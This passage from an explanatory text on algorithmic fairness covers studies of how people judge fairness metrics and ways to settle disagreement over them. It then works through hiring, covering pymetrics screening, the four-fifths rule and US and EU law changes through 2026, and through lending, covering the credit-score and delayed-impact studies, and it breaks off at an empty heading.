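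Much of this loss comes from choosing at random. With a perfect model, statistical parity would yield 55 completers, 35 from A and all 20 from B. The third director would therefore do well to look for better evidence about the applicants her model rejects, perhaps by giving them a trial lesson, before she chooses at random.

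## Who should choose, and what do affected people choose?

The three directors in the last example used the same data and made no arithmetic mistakes, yet they filled the 70 places differently. A statistician could tell each of them how many people would complete the course under her rule. But knowing statistics gives nobody special authority on whether poor schooling gives an applicant a claim to a place. An applicant who disagrees with a director can reasonably ask why her view should bind him. The choice therefore needs legitimacy as well as expertise, meaning that the people it binds should have good reason to accept it even if they would have chosen differently.

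Affected people also know things that experts miss. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tool for rescheduling Boston's school start times, which was meant to cut bus costs and improve racial equity. Its designers overlooked families with children at several schools, and the new times would have been hardest on low-income parents with inflexible working hours. The plan failed for lack of support.

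Researchers find out which principles people hold by asking them to rate the outcomes that different definitions of fairness allow, judge pairs of algorithms or cases, choose metrics and tolerances in an interface, or discuss those principles in a workshop.

### Two early experiments

For *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2019), Saxena, Huang and colleagues surveyed 200 Americans in 2018 about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants who each wanted all of it. Participants rated the fairness of three divisions: everything to the applicant with the better repayment rate, half each, or shares in proportion to repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional division gives about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants rated it fairer than an equal split for all four pairs of repayment rates tested. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant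 with the better rate, except when the rates were very far apart (90% and 10%, or 100% and 20%), where the ratings did not differ significantly. The paper calls the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", which is different from the calibration of scores.

A second experiment told 1,800 other people that one applicant was Black and the other white. Participants again preferred the proportional division overall. When the repayment rates were far apart and the applicant more likely to repay was Black, they preferred giving that applicant all the money to splitting it equally. They showed no such preference when that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

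These results are hard to apply to most automated decisions, because the director can't divide a place on a course the way a bank can divide money. The proportional division was also between the other two every time, so people who just like a compromise would have given similar ratings.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which group metric best predicts people's judgements. Participants saw ten imaginary people with their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After each answer, software picked the next pair to distinguish quickly between four metrics: statistical parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates and predictive parity. This took at most 20 questions per person, whereas a random sequence would have needed at least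 600.

Statistical parity matched the answers of 80 out of 100 people in a scenario about predicting crime and 73 out of 100 in one about predicting skin cancer. No other metric matched the answers of more than four people. The researchers had expected people to care about false positive and false negative rates in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario.

Statistical parity may have matched the most people's choices partly because it is the easiest metric to see in a picture of ten people. To check this, the researchers showed 20 people the calculated gap on every metric. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of them for crime but only 9 for cancer, which the paper wrongly reports as a majority.

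Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms. The first was right about 89% of women and 99% of men, the second about 90% and 92%, and the third about 86% of both. More people chose the first when the stakes were high, which the researchers interpret as putting accuracy before equality. But the third algorithm is less accurate than the first for both sexes, so people who rejected it may only have been objecting to levelling down, which means achieving equality by making everyone worse off.

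*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this kind of research assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. Srivastava and her co-authors call their work descriptive, but they also argue that the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness, which is a moral claim that a survey cannot establish.

### Asking people for their reasons

Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people for about 90 minutes each about a risk score that helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. Eight were social work students, five of whom had worked as social workers, and four were parents. For each of five traits, including the child's age and the family's race, participants said whether they supported each of three options for a fair algorithm, which were to ignore the trait, to flag the same share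 of each group (statistical parity), and to have equal error rates across groups. They supported equal error rates in 66.7% of their answers, statistical parity in 43.3% and ignoring the trait in 41.7%.

These percentages mean little without the participants' explanations. Some participants thought the question was whether equal rates would be enough for fairness, some thought it was whether fairness requires equal rates, and others thought it was whether anyone should force the algorithm to produce them. One parent answered "no" to statistical parity because he thought a fair algorithm could have unequal rates, although he would have liked them to be similar. Several people who supported equal error rates also opposed making predictions worse for one group, which is sometimes the only way to equalize the rates.

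Participants also compared 14 pairs of cases and said which child, if either, the algorithm should put first. All 12 agreed on just one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people would put the younger child first and five would treat the children equally. Disagreement like this would make it hard to settle on a similarity measure for individual fairness.

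In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people without AI expertise more control. Each spent nearly two hours assessing a model that rated 200 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Participants chose which features to protect, picked or invented a metric for each, and said how much unfairness they would accept. The analysis covers the 26 who were concerned with the model's outcomes and excludes four who cared about which information the model should use.

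The 26 participants produced 128 pairs of a feature and a metric. On average, each chose about six features, often including ones that the law does not protect, such as whether an applicant had a telephone. Twenty people used different metrics for different features, and only six used one approach throughout. Their most common choices were:

| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
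| A metric of the participant's own | 28 |
| True positive rate parity | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar applicants get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Statistical parity | 0 |

The first row is misleading. The interface defined counterfactual fairness as getting the same result when one feature changes and everything else on record stays the same. Unlike the causal version, this test ignores the feature's effects on the rest of the record, so a model passes once developers delete the feature from its data. Participants who chose this metric to stop age from affecting anyone's loan may have chosen a much weaker protection than they wanted.

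Participants accepted only small gaps between groups. Those who paired equalized odds with foreign-worker status, for instance, accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, while developers often allow 10%. Such a limit may be too small to check on 200 applicants, because a single decision changes the selection rate of a group of 25 by four percentage points. Participants also set each limit separately. They ranked their choices at the end, but the ranking does not show how much of one metric they would give up for another when the two conflict.

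Statistical parity matched most people's judgements in Srivastava's 2019 study, but no one chose it in the credit study by Luo and colleagues. The studies differed in both subject and task. Srivastava's participants looked at pictures and picked the more discriminatory algorithm, while Luo's participants read about each metric's strengths and limitations. A director who wanted support for adopting or rejecting statistical parity could probably get it by choosing the right study design.

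### Do people understand what they are choosing?

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed, on four metrics, how fairly an algorithm suggested vacancies to different groups. Each participant chose a trait, such as gender, and tried to find the group that was worst off. Of the 70 participants, 42 succeeded, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, usually naming the trait instead of the group.

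Participants did not need much understanding to find the group, since the dashboard displayed the worst scores. On a separate test of how the metrics and the overall fairness score worked, the median result rose from 39.6% before participants used the dashboard to 43.2% afterward. People who already knew about fairness metrics felt they understood the dashboard better, but scored little better on the test. Only the time participants spent on the task significantly predicted whether they found the right group.

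Verheyden and colleagues worry that someone might wrongly take a high impact ratio to mean that an algorithm is fair. By the paper's own definition, however, a high ratio does mean nearly equal selection rates, so this person would be right about the rates. If specialists can mix up the direction of a metric in print, people at a public meeting certainly can too. They may do better with questions about consequences, such as how many capable applicants from each group would lose a place.

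### Concerns beyond distribution

Every study discussed so far gave people a distribution to judge. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) instead held workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums to borrowers around the world and whose algorithms affect which borrowers a lender sees. Nine employees from five departments took part in three workshops of two one-hour sessions each, and discussed how to make search results and personalized emails fair.

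Some of the participants' concerns were about distribution, such as which countries' loans get funded, and others were about how Kiva treats people. A large photo of a smiling face can help a lender see a borrower as a person, but it also gives that borrower an advantage over someone with a worse photo. Participants also disagreed about who should decide what counts as a deserving loan. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about Kiva "playing God" and wanted to let lenders choose for themselves.

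All three workshops agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were the funding rates of loans that were about to expire or nearly funded, and lender conversion, which one participant described as the number of lenders who come back. Nobody could say how to combine the indicators into an overall verdict, or how improving one would affect the others.

No borrowers or lenders took part. The employees were there partly because they knew what both groups needed, but Kiva also has its own reasons to want lenders to return. Its staff argued that more lending helps borrowers as a whole, which is plausible, but a borrower whose loan is never recommended might disagree.

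### What can people's preferences justify?

Preferences can change with facts that have little to do with justice. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning, about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. Participants preferred a joint system with equal accuracy for both races when they were told that separate models for each race were equally accurate, or were told nothing about how the separate models compared. When they learned that one race's model was 10 percentage points more accurate, they gave the highest average rating to a joint system that kept the gap. They rated it above a system that raised accuracy for the other race to the same level, although the evidence for this preference was weaker.

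That result is odd, because raising one group's accuracy would have harmed nobody. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that the better system was possible. Under either explanation, the result doesn't show that they thought patients of one race had a weaker claim to a correct diagnosis.

These studies offer little evidence that the people who make decisions disagree with the people affected by them. Cheng and colleagues found no difference between parents and social workers, though with 12 participants they could have missed one, and they recruited the parents through social media and parent groups instead of through the county agency. Verheyden's job seekers and human resources staff did equally well on the test, but it measured understanding, not preferences. Luo's participants chose differently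 from AI experts, but the study compared their choices with what experts usually do, which also depends on law and convenience.

Most participants also had no personal stake in the decisions. Luo's participants were not told how the model would rate them, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people might answer differently if they were subject to the algorithm's decisions. The training programme's applicants would know that group A would get 15 fewer places under statistical parity, so their disagreement could be as much about who gets those places as about what is fair.

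A majority can also support an unjust rule. For *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions in hiring, mortgages, health insurance and prison sentencing. When accuracy conflicted with avoiding bias, from 68% (hiring) to 80% (sentencing) chose one of the two more accurate options, which had moderate or strong bias.

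In the hiring question, the biased system favoured brunettes and the only unbiased option gave highly incorrect results, so the answers do not show that most Americans would accept racial discrimination in return for accuracy. Bosri and colleagues also found that many participants considered incorrect results unfair in themselves. Even a carefully worded survey would not settle whether discrimination is acceptable. If group B made up a tenth of a town, a large majority could vote to give its applicants no places at all, but those applicants would still have a claim to places. Basic protections against discrimination therefore have to limit what a vote can decide.

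Within those limits, such studies are most useful for finding objections that experts have overlooked and for showing which judgement people disagree about. If applicants in both groups explained that dropping out had left them in debt, the director would have a reason to compare the groups' false positives, which she would not have if she knew only that 60% of them preferred equalized odds.

### Settling the disagreement

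Suppose the director consults widely and people still disagree. She could hold a vote, which gives everyone an equal say and ends the argument by a fixed date. She would first have to decide who may vote, since applicants, employers and taxpayers all have an interest in the programme. Even then, there may be no winner. Three groups of voters of equal size might judge the rules from the last example by different results:

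| What the voters care about | Keep the model | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most completers overall | 56 | 47.8 | 44.8 |
| Smallest gap in false positive rates | 15 points | 0 points | 9 points |
| Most completers from group B | 16 | 13.7 | 16.8 |

Two thirds of the voters prefer keeping the model over equalized odds, two thirds prefer equalized odds over statistical parity, and two thirds prefer statistical parity over keeping the model. This is called a Condorcet cycle. If the director puts two rules to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so she can choose the result by choosing the order of the votes. Giving points for first, second and third place produces a three-way tie.

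Deliberation might do better, because people who have to give reasons can discover that they misread a metric or forgot about someone. Ten of Luo's 26 participants revised their priorities on reflection during the session, though they worked alone. The main danger is that a group will follow its most confident members. Verheyden and colleagues found that some participants were confident but understood little, while others understood a good deal but doubted it. They suggest testing people's understanding and giving more weight to those who do well. That would prevent some mistakes, but it could give less say to people with less time or education, who may have the most at stake. It seems fairer to use the test to find out what needs explaining again, which Verheyden and colleagues also recommend.

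People can sometimes agree on a metric for different reasons. One person may support statistical parity because she thinks the instructors mark group B too harshly, and another because he thinks B's schools are unjustly poor. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls these incompletely theorized agreements, and they let people act together without first settling the philosophical dispute. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues hope for something similar at Kiva, where departments with different priorities could discuss the same set of indicators without fully agreeing about fairness. But such an agreement can end when the facts change. If re-marking showed that the instructors were fair, the first person would no longer have a reason to support parity, though the second still would.

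The director could also make the decision herself and publish her reasons, including the claim she recognized, the errors she accepted and the alternatives she rejected. This requires no consensus and gives applicants something specific to challenge. But it leaves all the power with her, and she could write the reasons after choosing the metric that suited her. Publication is much more useful when someone else can make her reconsider, such as a regulator, a court or a panel that includes applicants. The reasons should be in language applicants can understand. "We filled 15 places by lottery so that both groups would have the same chance" is easier to dispute than "The programme satisfies statistical parity."

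## How does the choice work out in hiring?

Employers seldom design a screening rule themselves, as the director of the training programme did. Many buy a model from a vendor, whose choices about labels and fairness affect applicants at many companies. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies about 4.2 million applications screened by the models of one such vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. These models can pass or fail the usual American test for discrimination, depending on which applications an auditor counts together.

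### From games to an impact ratio

Applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. A model for the position scores each applicant's play between 0 and 1. Scores above 0.5 become "recommend" and lower ones "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. The employer still decides whom to interview, but each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

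The test for racial gaps was based on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, the official term for a substantially lower selection rate.

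When few people apply, a low ratio can arise by chance, so the gap must also be statistically significant. Let s₁ and s₂ be the selection rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ their numbers of applicants, and s the selection rate of both groups together. The gap is significant if

**(s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] ≥ 1.96**

Suppose a model recommends 14 of 20 white applicants and 10 of 20 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.71, but the formula gives only 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance. If the model instead recommends 140 of 200 white applicants and 100 of 200 Black applicants, the ratio is the same but the formula gives 4.1, and the position fails the test.

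The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates. A model that recommends 95% of white applicants and 78% of Black applicants passes with a ratio of 0.82, although it rejects Black applicants more than four times as often (22% against 5%). Someone who cares mainly about the harm of being rejected could reasonably compare rejection rates instead.

### Passing overall and failing job by job

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, every group passed. When they tested each position separately, many positions failed:

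| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

The positions that failed for Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them.

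Both sets of results are correct. The researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, imagines a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
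|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 | 560 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,160 of 2,000 | 0.86 |

A large gap in some positions can also disappear from the total because most positions have small gaps, even if no position favours Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions that failed for them. If the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have gone through, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Across all of the roughly 155,000 applications from Black applicants, the same shortfall is only about 7 points, too little to bring the overall ratio below 0.8.

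The 10.6% figure includes a correction because some of the several hundred positions would fail by chance. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions fail. The corrected figure better estimates how common the problem is, but a regulator investigating a single employer might start from the uncorrected test.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported it, so they expect their results to understate the total adverse impact. The number of people affected is very likely higher than reported, but the percentage could be higher or lower, since people who report their race may apply for different jobs from those who don't.

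### Which applications belong together?

Bommasani and colleagues argue for testing positions separately because the agencies wrote their guidance to identify discrimination by a single employer. There is also a moral reason to test them separately, since a Black applicant whom the finance model unfairly rejects gains nothing when the warehouse model recommends somebody else. Pooling the positions would be appropriate if applicants had a claim only to some job or other, or if the claim belonged to the group rather than its members, but few applicants would accept either view of what they are owed.

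Testing each step separately can hide unfairness as well. Hiring usually has several stages, and their impact ratios multiply. If a group's ratio is 0.85 at the screening, interview and final offer, every stage passes, but the group's ratio for getting the job is 0.85³, or 0.61. The pymetrics data cover only the screening.

For someone out of work, the whole job search may matter more than any one position. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average 41.8% chance of rejection, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor result can count against her at every employer that uses pymetrics.

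The researchers also had pymetrics run 495 models on 939 applicants, including models for jobs they had never applied for. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models, so by the vendor's own standards everyone was suitable for something. But under more realistic assumptions about where people apply, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

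For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that rejections by different companies looked independent. This is weaker evidence against shared algorithms than it seems, because the experimenters had made the résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, so separate human recruiters would probably turn down some of the same people. Nobody measured whether the applicants whom pymetrics's models kept rejecting could have done the jobs. Comparing racial groups would not reveal that the same people were being rejected everywhere, since those people need not share a race.

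### What the models learn to predict

The impact ratio has an advantage here because it does not use a label. To train a model for a position, pymetrics uses at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples and random profiles from its own database as negative ones. So the model learns to distinguish people who hold the job from people in general.

Equalized odds on this label would require the model to recommend the same share of current employees in each racial group, and the same share of random profiles in each group. That would test fairness only if everyone who held the job deserved it and no one else did. But some employees are mediocre, and some people in the database might have excelled if they had applied. A model that predicted this label perfectly would recommend only people who already worked there.

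The label also leaves out anyone the company wrongly rejected in the past. If the company turned away good Black applicants for years, they are missing from the positive examples, so the true positive rate doesn't count them. Even for current employees, the rate may be too unreliable to use. If 45 of the 50 are white and 5 are Black, one more mistake about a Black employee changes that group's rate by 20 percentage points.

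Pymetrics tries to prevent racial gaps. Outside researchers examined seven of its models in a study the company funded and found that it had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A model may pass a test for adverse impact in development but fail it in use because the people who apply for a job differ from those in the training data, so an employer needs to repeat the test on its actual applicants.

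### Three employers and one position

Suppose the employer with the finance position gives all 2,000 applicants a trial, and finds out who could do the job now and who could do it after three months' training:

| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended | 400 | 600 |
| Could do the job now | 400, including 320 recommended | 600, including 480 recommended |
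| Could do it after training | 700, including 350 recommended | 700, including 560 recommended |

An employer who believes in formal equality of opportunity compares people who can do the job now. In each racial group, the model recommends 80% of these people, and 80% of those it recommends can do the job. This employer would see the impact ratio of 0.67 as a good reason to investigate, but would find nothing to correct. To reach that conclusion, the employer needs a measure of performance that does not depend on prejudiced supervisors. The employer also needs results for some of the people the model rejected, which most employers never get.

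A Rawlsian employer wants people with equal talent and ambition to have equal prospects. Performance after training is an imperfect sign of talent, but it is better than present skill because training makes up for some of what people missed earlier. The model recommends half of the Black applicants who could do the job after training and 80% of the white ones, which is a serious problem for this employer. Rawls was concerned with social origin in general, so the employer would also want to compare applicants by their parents' occupations or the schools they went to, and would need more than vendors' usual records of race and gender to do so.

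A luck egalitarian who follows Roemer ranks applicants within their own group and recommends the same share of each group, in this case the top 50%. This employer therefore needs a ratio of 1.0, and 0.8 is too lenient. The employer also needs evidence that the gap comes from circumstances rather than choices, and someone must decide which circumstances define a group. A stricter luck egalitarian would object to using the games at all, because they measure processing speed, which few people choose.

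Recommending people at equal rates, 500 from each group, lowers the number of recommended people who can do the job now from 800 to about 733 if the model cannot rank people within its two categories and the employer draws lots. If the employer provides training, the number who can eventually do the job falls only from 910 to 875. An employer who wants equal selection rates therefore has a practical reason to pay for training as well.

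### How American law combines the tests

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the law covers practices that look neutral as well as deliberate discrimination. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black people at a higher rate than white people, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

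Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the part of the Justice Department that gives legal advice to the government, describes the three steps of such a case:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
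3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step is a loose version of statistical parity, and the second adds the formal view that relevant qualifications can justify unequal selection. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers defend a test mainly with a validation study, for example by showing that scores predict performance or that the test samples the actual work. The finance employer has a strong defence, because 80% of the people the model recommends can do the job, compared with 13% of the Black applicants and 30% of the white applicants it rejects. The applicant could propose hiring people who need three months' training, but a court might not consider that equally effective, since it costs more. Title VII therefore protects something close to formal equality, and a Rawlsian employer would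 have to do more than the law requires.

This is also why Bommasani and colleagues cannot say that any employer broke the law. They don't know how well the games predict job performance, or whether the vendor could have built a less discriminatory model at similar cost. Evidence that a model can tell current employees from random people would be a weak defence, because it does not show that high scorers do better work.

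The 1991 amendments also forbid employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The luck-egalitarian employer therefore can't lower the cut-off for Black applicants, although that would be the simplest way to equalize selection rates. Throwing the results out is risky too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. It is safer to act before anyone takes the test, for example by recruiting more widely or dropping a game that does not predict performance.

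### The rules in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the EEOC told its offices that September to close all investigations of disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. People whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters that allowed them to sue on their own.

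In an opinion issued June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional, because the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions by race, as New Haven did. Under its reading of Title VII, a gap in results matters only as evidence that someone probably discriminated on purpose. In its view, employers need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job. Duke Power had relied on similar requirements. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports former EEOC leaders' objection that this presumption contradicts both the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions.

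The change would matter a lot for automated screening, where training on current employees can produce a large unintended gap. The opinion also treats even a neutral-looking change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that constrains its models to avoid adverse impact, as pymetrics did, might then be sued for doing so.

Federal agencies have begun to act on this view. The EEOC rescinded its affirmative action guidelines on July 6, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, and the EEOC (2026) proposed later that month to stop collecting employers' annual reports on workforce demographics. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but still requires job-related selection. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves, according to the National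 Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Title VII has not changed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, although they will have less help from federal investigators.

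Some states and cities have their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools and publication of their impact ratios, but sets no minimum ratio. City guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine the data. A vendor could therefore publish a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without mentioning the positions that fail. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect because employers can decide whether it covers them.

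Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and evidence that they tested a system for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit. The regulations don't prescribe a fairness metric.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter or evaluate job applicants as high-risk, but it does not choose a fairness metric for them. Its duties for these systems, which include examining training data for bias and providing for human oversight, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The EU's ban on indirect discrimination already applies to employers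 who screen applicants with software.

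## How does the choice work out in lending?

A borrower either repays or defaults, which gives lenders a clearer label than most employers have. But lenders see it only for the people who got a loan. Suppose a bank lends to 60 of 100 applicants and 54 of them repay. If 6 of the 40 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the bank's true positive rate is 54 out of 60, or 90%. If 36 of them would have repaid, it is 54 out of 90, or 60%. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so they are enough to check statistical parity and predictive parity, but not true positive rate parity. Lending to some rejected applicants at random would let the bank estimate this rate, but it would also lead to more defaults. Defaults hurt borrowers too, so a higher approval rate is not always better for a group.

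### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues proposed true positive rate parity in 2016, with loans as one of their main examples. They tested it on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. The label was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Because the label covers any account, it doesn't depend on one bank's decisions, but the data still leave out people with no credit record.

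Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score did not default. Hardt and colleagues imagined a lender who breaks even at that point, so that a loan to a defaulter costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing a repayer (82/18). They then compared five rules:

| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
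| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| True positive rate parity | For each race, a score that approves the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Two scores for each race, with a lottery for people between them | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | For each race, a score that approves the same share of people | 69.8% |

Within each race, the cut-off for true positive rate parity falls between the most profitable cut-off and the one for statistical parity. Among people who would not default, Black people were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people under the race-blind rule, but more likely under statistical parity.

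Equalized odds is expensive because the scores predict default better for white people than for other groups, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy and treat every group as if it were the hardest to predict. Also requiring equal false positive rates costs 12.6 points of profit. The main effect of this requirement is to stop white defaulters from being refused more often than other defaulters, a result few people would think worth the lost profit.

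The percentages are not estimates of a real bank's losses, because they count defaults on any account, not just on the new loan. At a score of 620, about 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% on a given new loan. Hardt and colleagues used the more common outcome because it shows the differences between the rules more clearly.

The study also argues that true positive rate parity gives lenders the right incentive. A bank that only maximizes profit may refuse most of a small group because working out who would repay isn't worth the effort. Under parity, it has to approve that group's repayers at the same rate as other groups' repayers, so it lends to more people who default until its predictions improve. The bank then loses money because of its own poor information, but the extra defaulters are also harmed, and the study doesn't count their losses.

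### When a fairness constraint lowers a group's scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model that does count them. Buijsman's warning about statistical parity in lending came from this work. Let ρ be the chance that someone with a given score repays. A loan then has two expected effects:

bank's gain = ρ × (profit if repaid) − (1 − ρ) × (loss on default)

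change in score = ρ × (rise if repaid) − (1 − ρ) × (fall on default)

Liu and colleagues assume that a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group, and that a refusal leaves the score unchanged. They calculate a lending rule's effect on a group by multiplying, at each score, the share of the group with that score by the chance of a loan and by the expected change in score from a loan, then adding up the results. The group's average score rises if the total is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative, which they call "active harm".

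They also assume that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score, since a default costs the bank the sum it lent while a repayment earns it only interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximizes profit alone never lowers a group's average score, because it lends only to people whose scores should rise.

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and adds 50 points to the borrower's score, while a default costs the bank $4,000 and takes away 100 points. The bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%, and the borrower's score breaks even at two thirds. Group A has 900 applicants and group B has 100:

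| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B | Bank's expected gain per loan | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 630 | 30 | $500 | +35 |
| 70% | 90 | 20 | −$500 | +5 |
| 10% | 180 | 50 | −$3,500 | −85 |

To maximize profit, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, which is 70% of group A and 30% of group B. If it must satisfy statistical parity, it could cut lending to A or extend lending to B. Group A is so much larger that extending loans to B is cheaper. The bank lends to 70 people in B, including 20 with a 10% chance of repaying, of whom 18 will default. Averaged over all 100 applicants in B, the results are:

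| Rule | Loans to A | Loans to B | Bank's profit | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 630 | 30 | $330,000 | +10.5 |
| True positive rate parity | 630 | about 49 | about $320,500 | +11.4 |
| Statistical parity | 630 | 70 | $250,000 | −5.5 |

Statistical parity costs the bank $80,000 and leaves group B worse off than if the bank had ignored fairness. The harm to B depends on B being the smaller group. If the groups were the same size, the bank would lose more on B's weakest applicants than it earned on A's strongest, so it would lend to at most half of each group. B's average score would still rise.

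True positive rate parity works well here, but Liu and colleagues show that it can cause harm, sometimes in cases where statistical parity would help. True positive rate parity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If nearly all of B's applicants were either very likely or very unlikely to repay, a profit-seeking bank might already approve a larger share of repayers in B than in A, and it could then meet the parity requirement by approving fewer applicants in B.

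The case for a fairness constraint is stronger when the bank underestimates how likely group B is to repay. The bank then refuses people who would repay, so it can expand lending further before scores start to fall.

Liu and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't compare groups. The bank sets a limit on how much profit it will give up and, within that limit, makes the loans that raise B's average score the most. In the example, it would lend to all 50 people in B with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Scores would rise 11.5 points on average, and profit would be $320,000. This works only if the bank can predict how loans will affect people, which is harder than predicting repayment.

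### What later work has added

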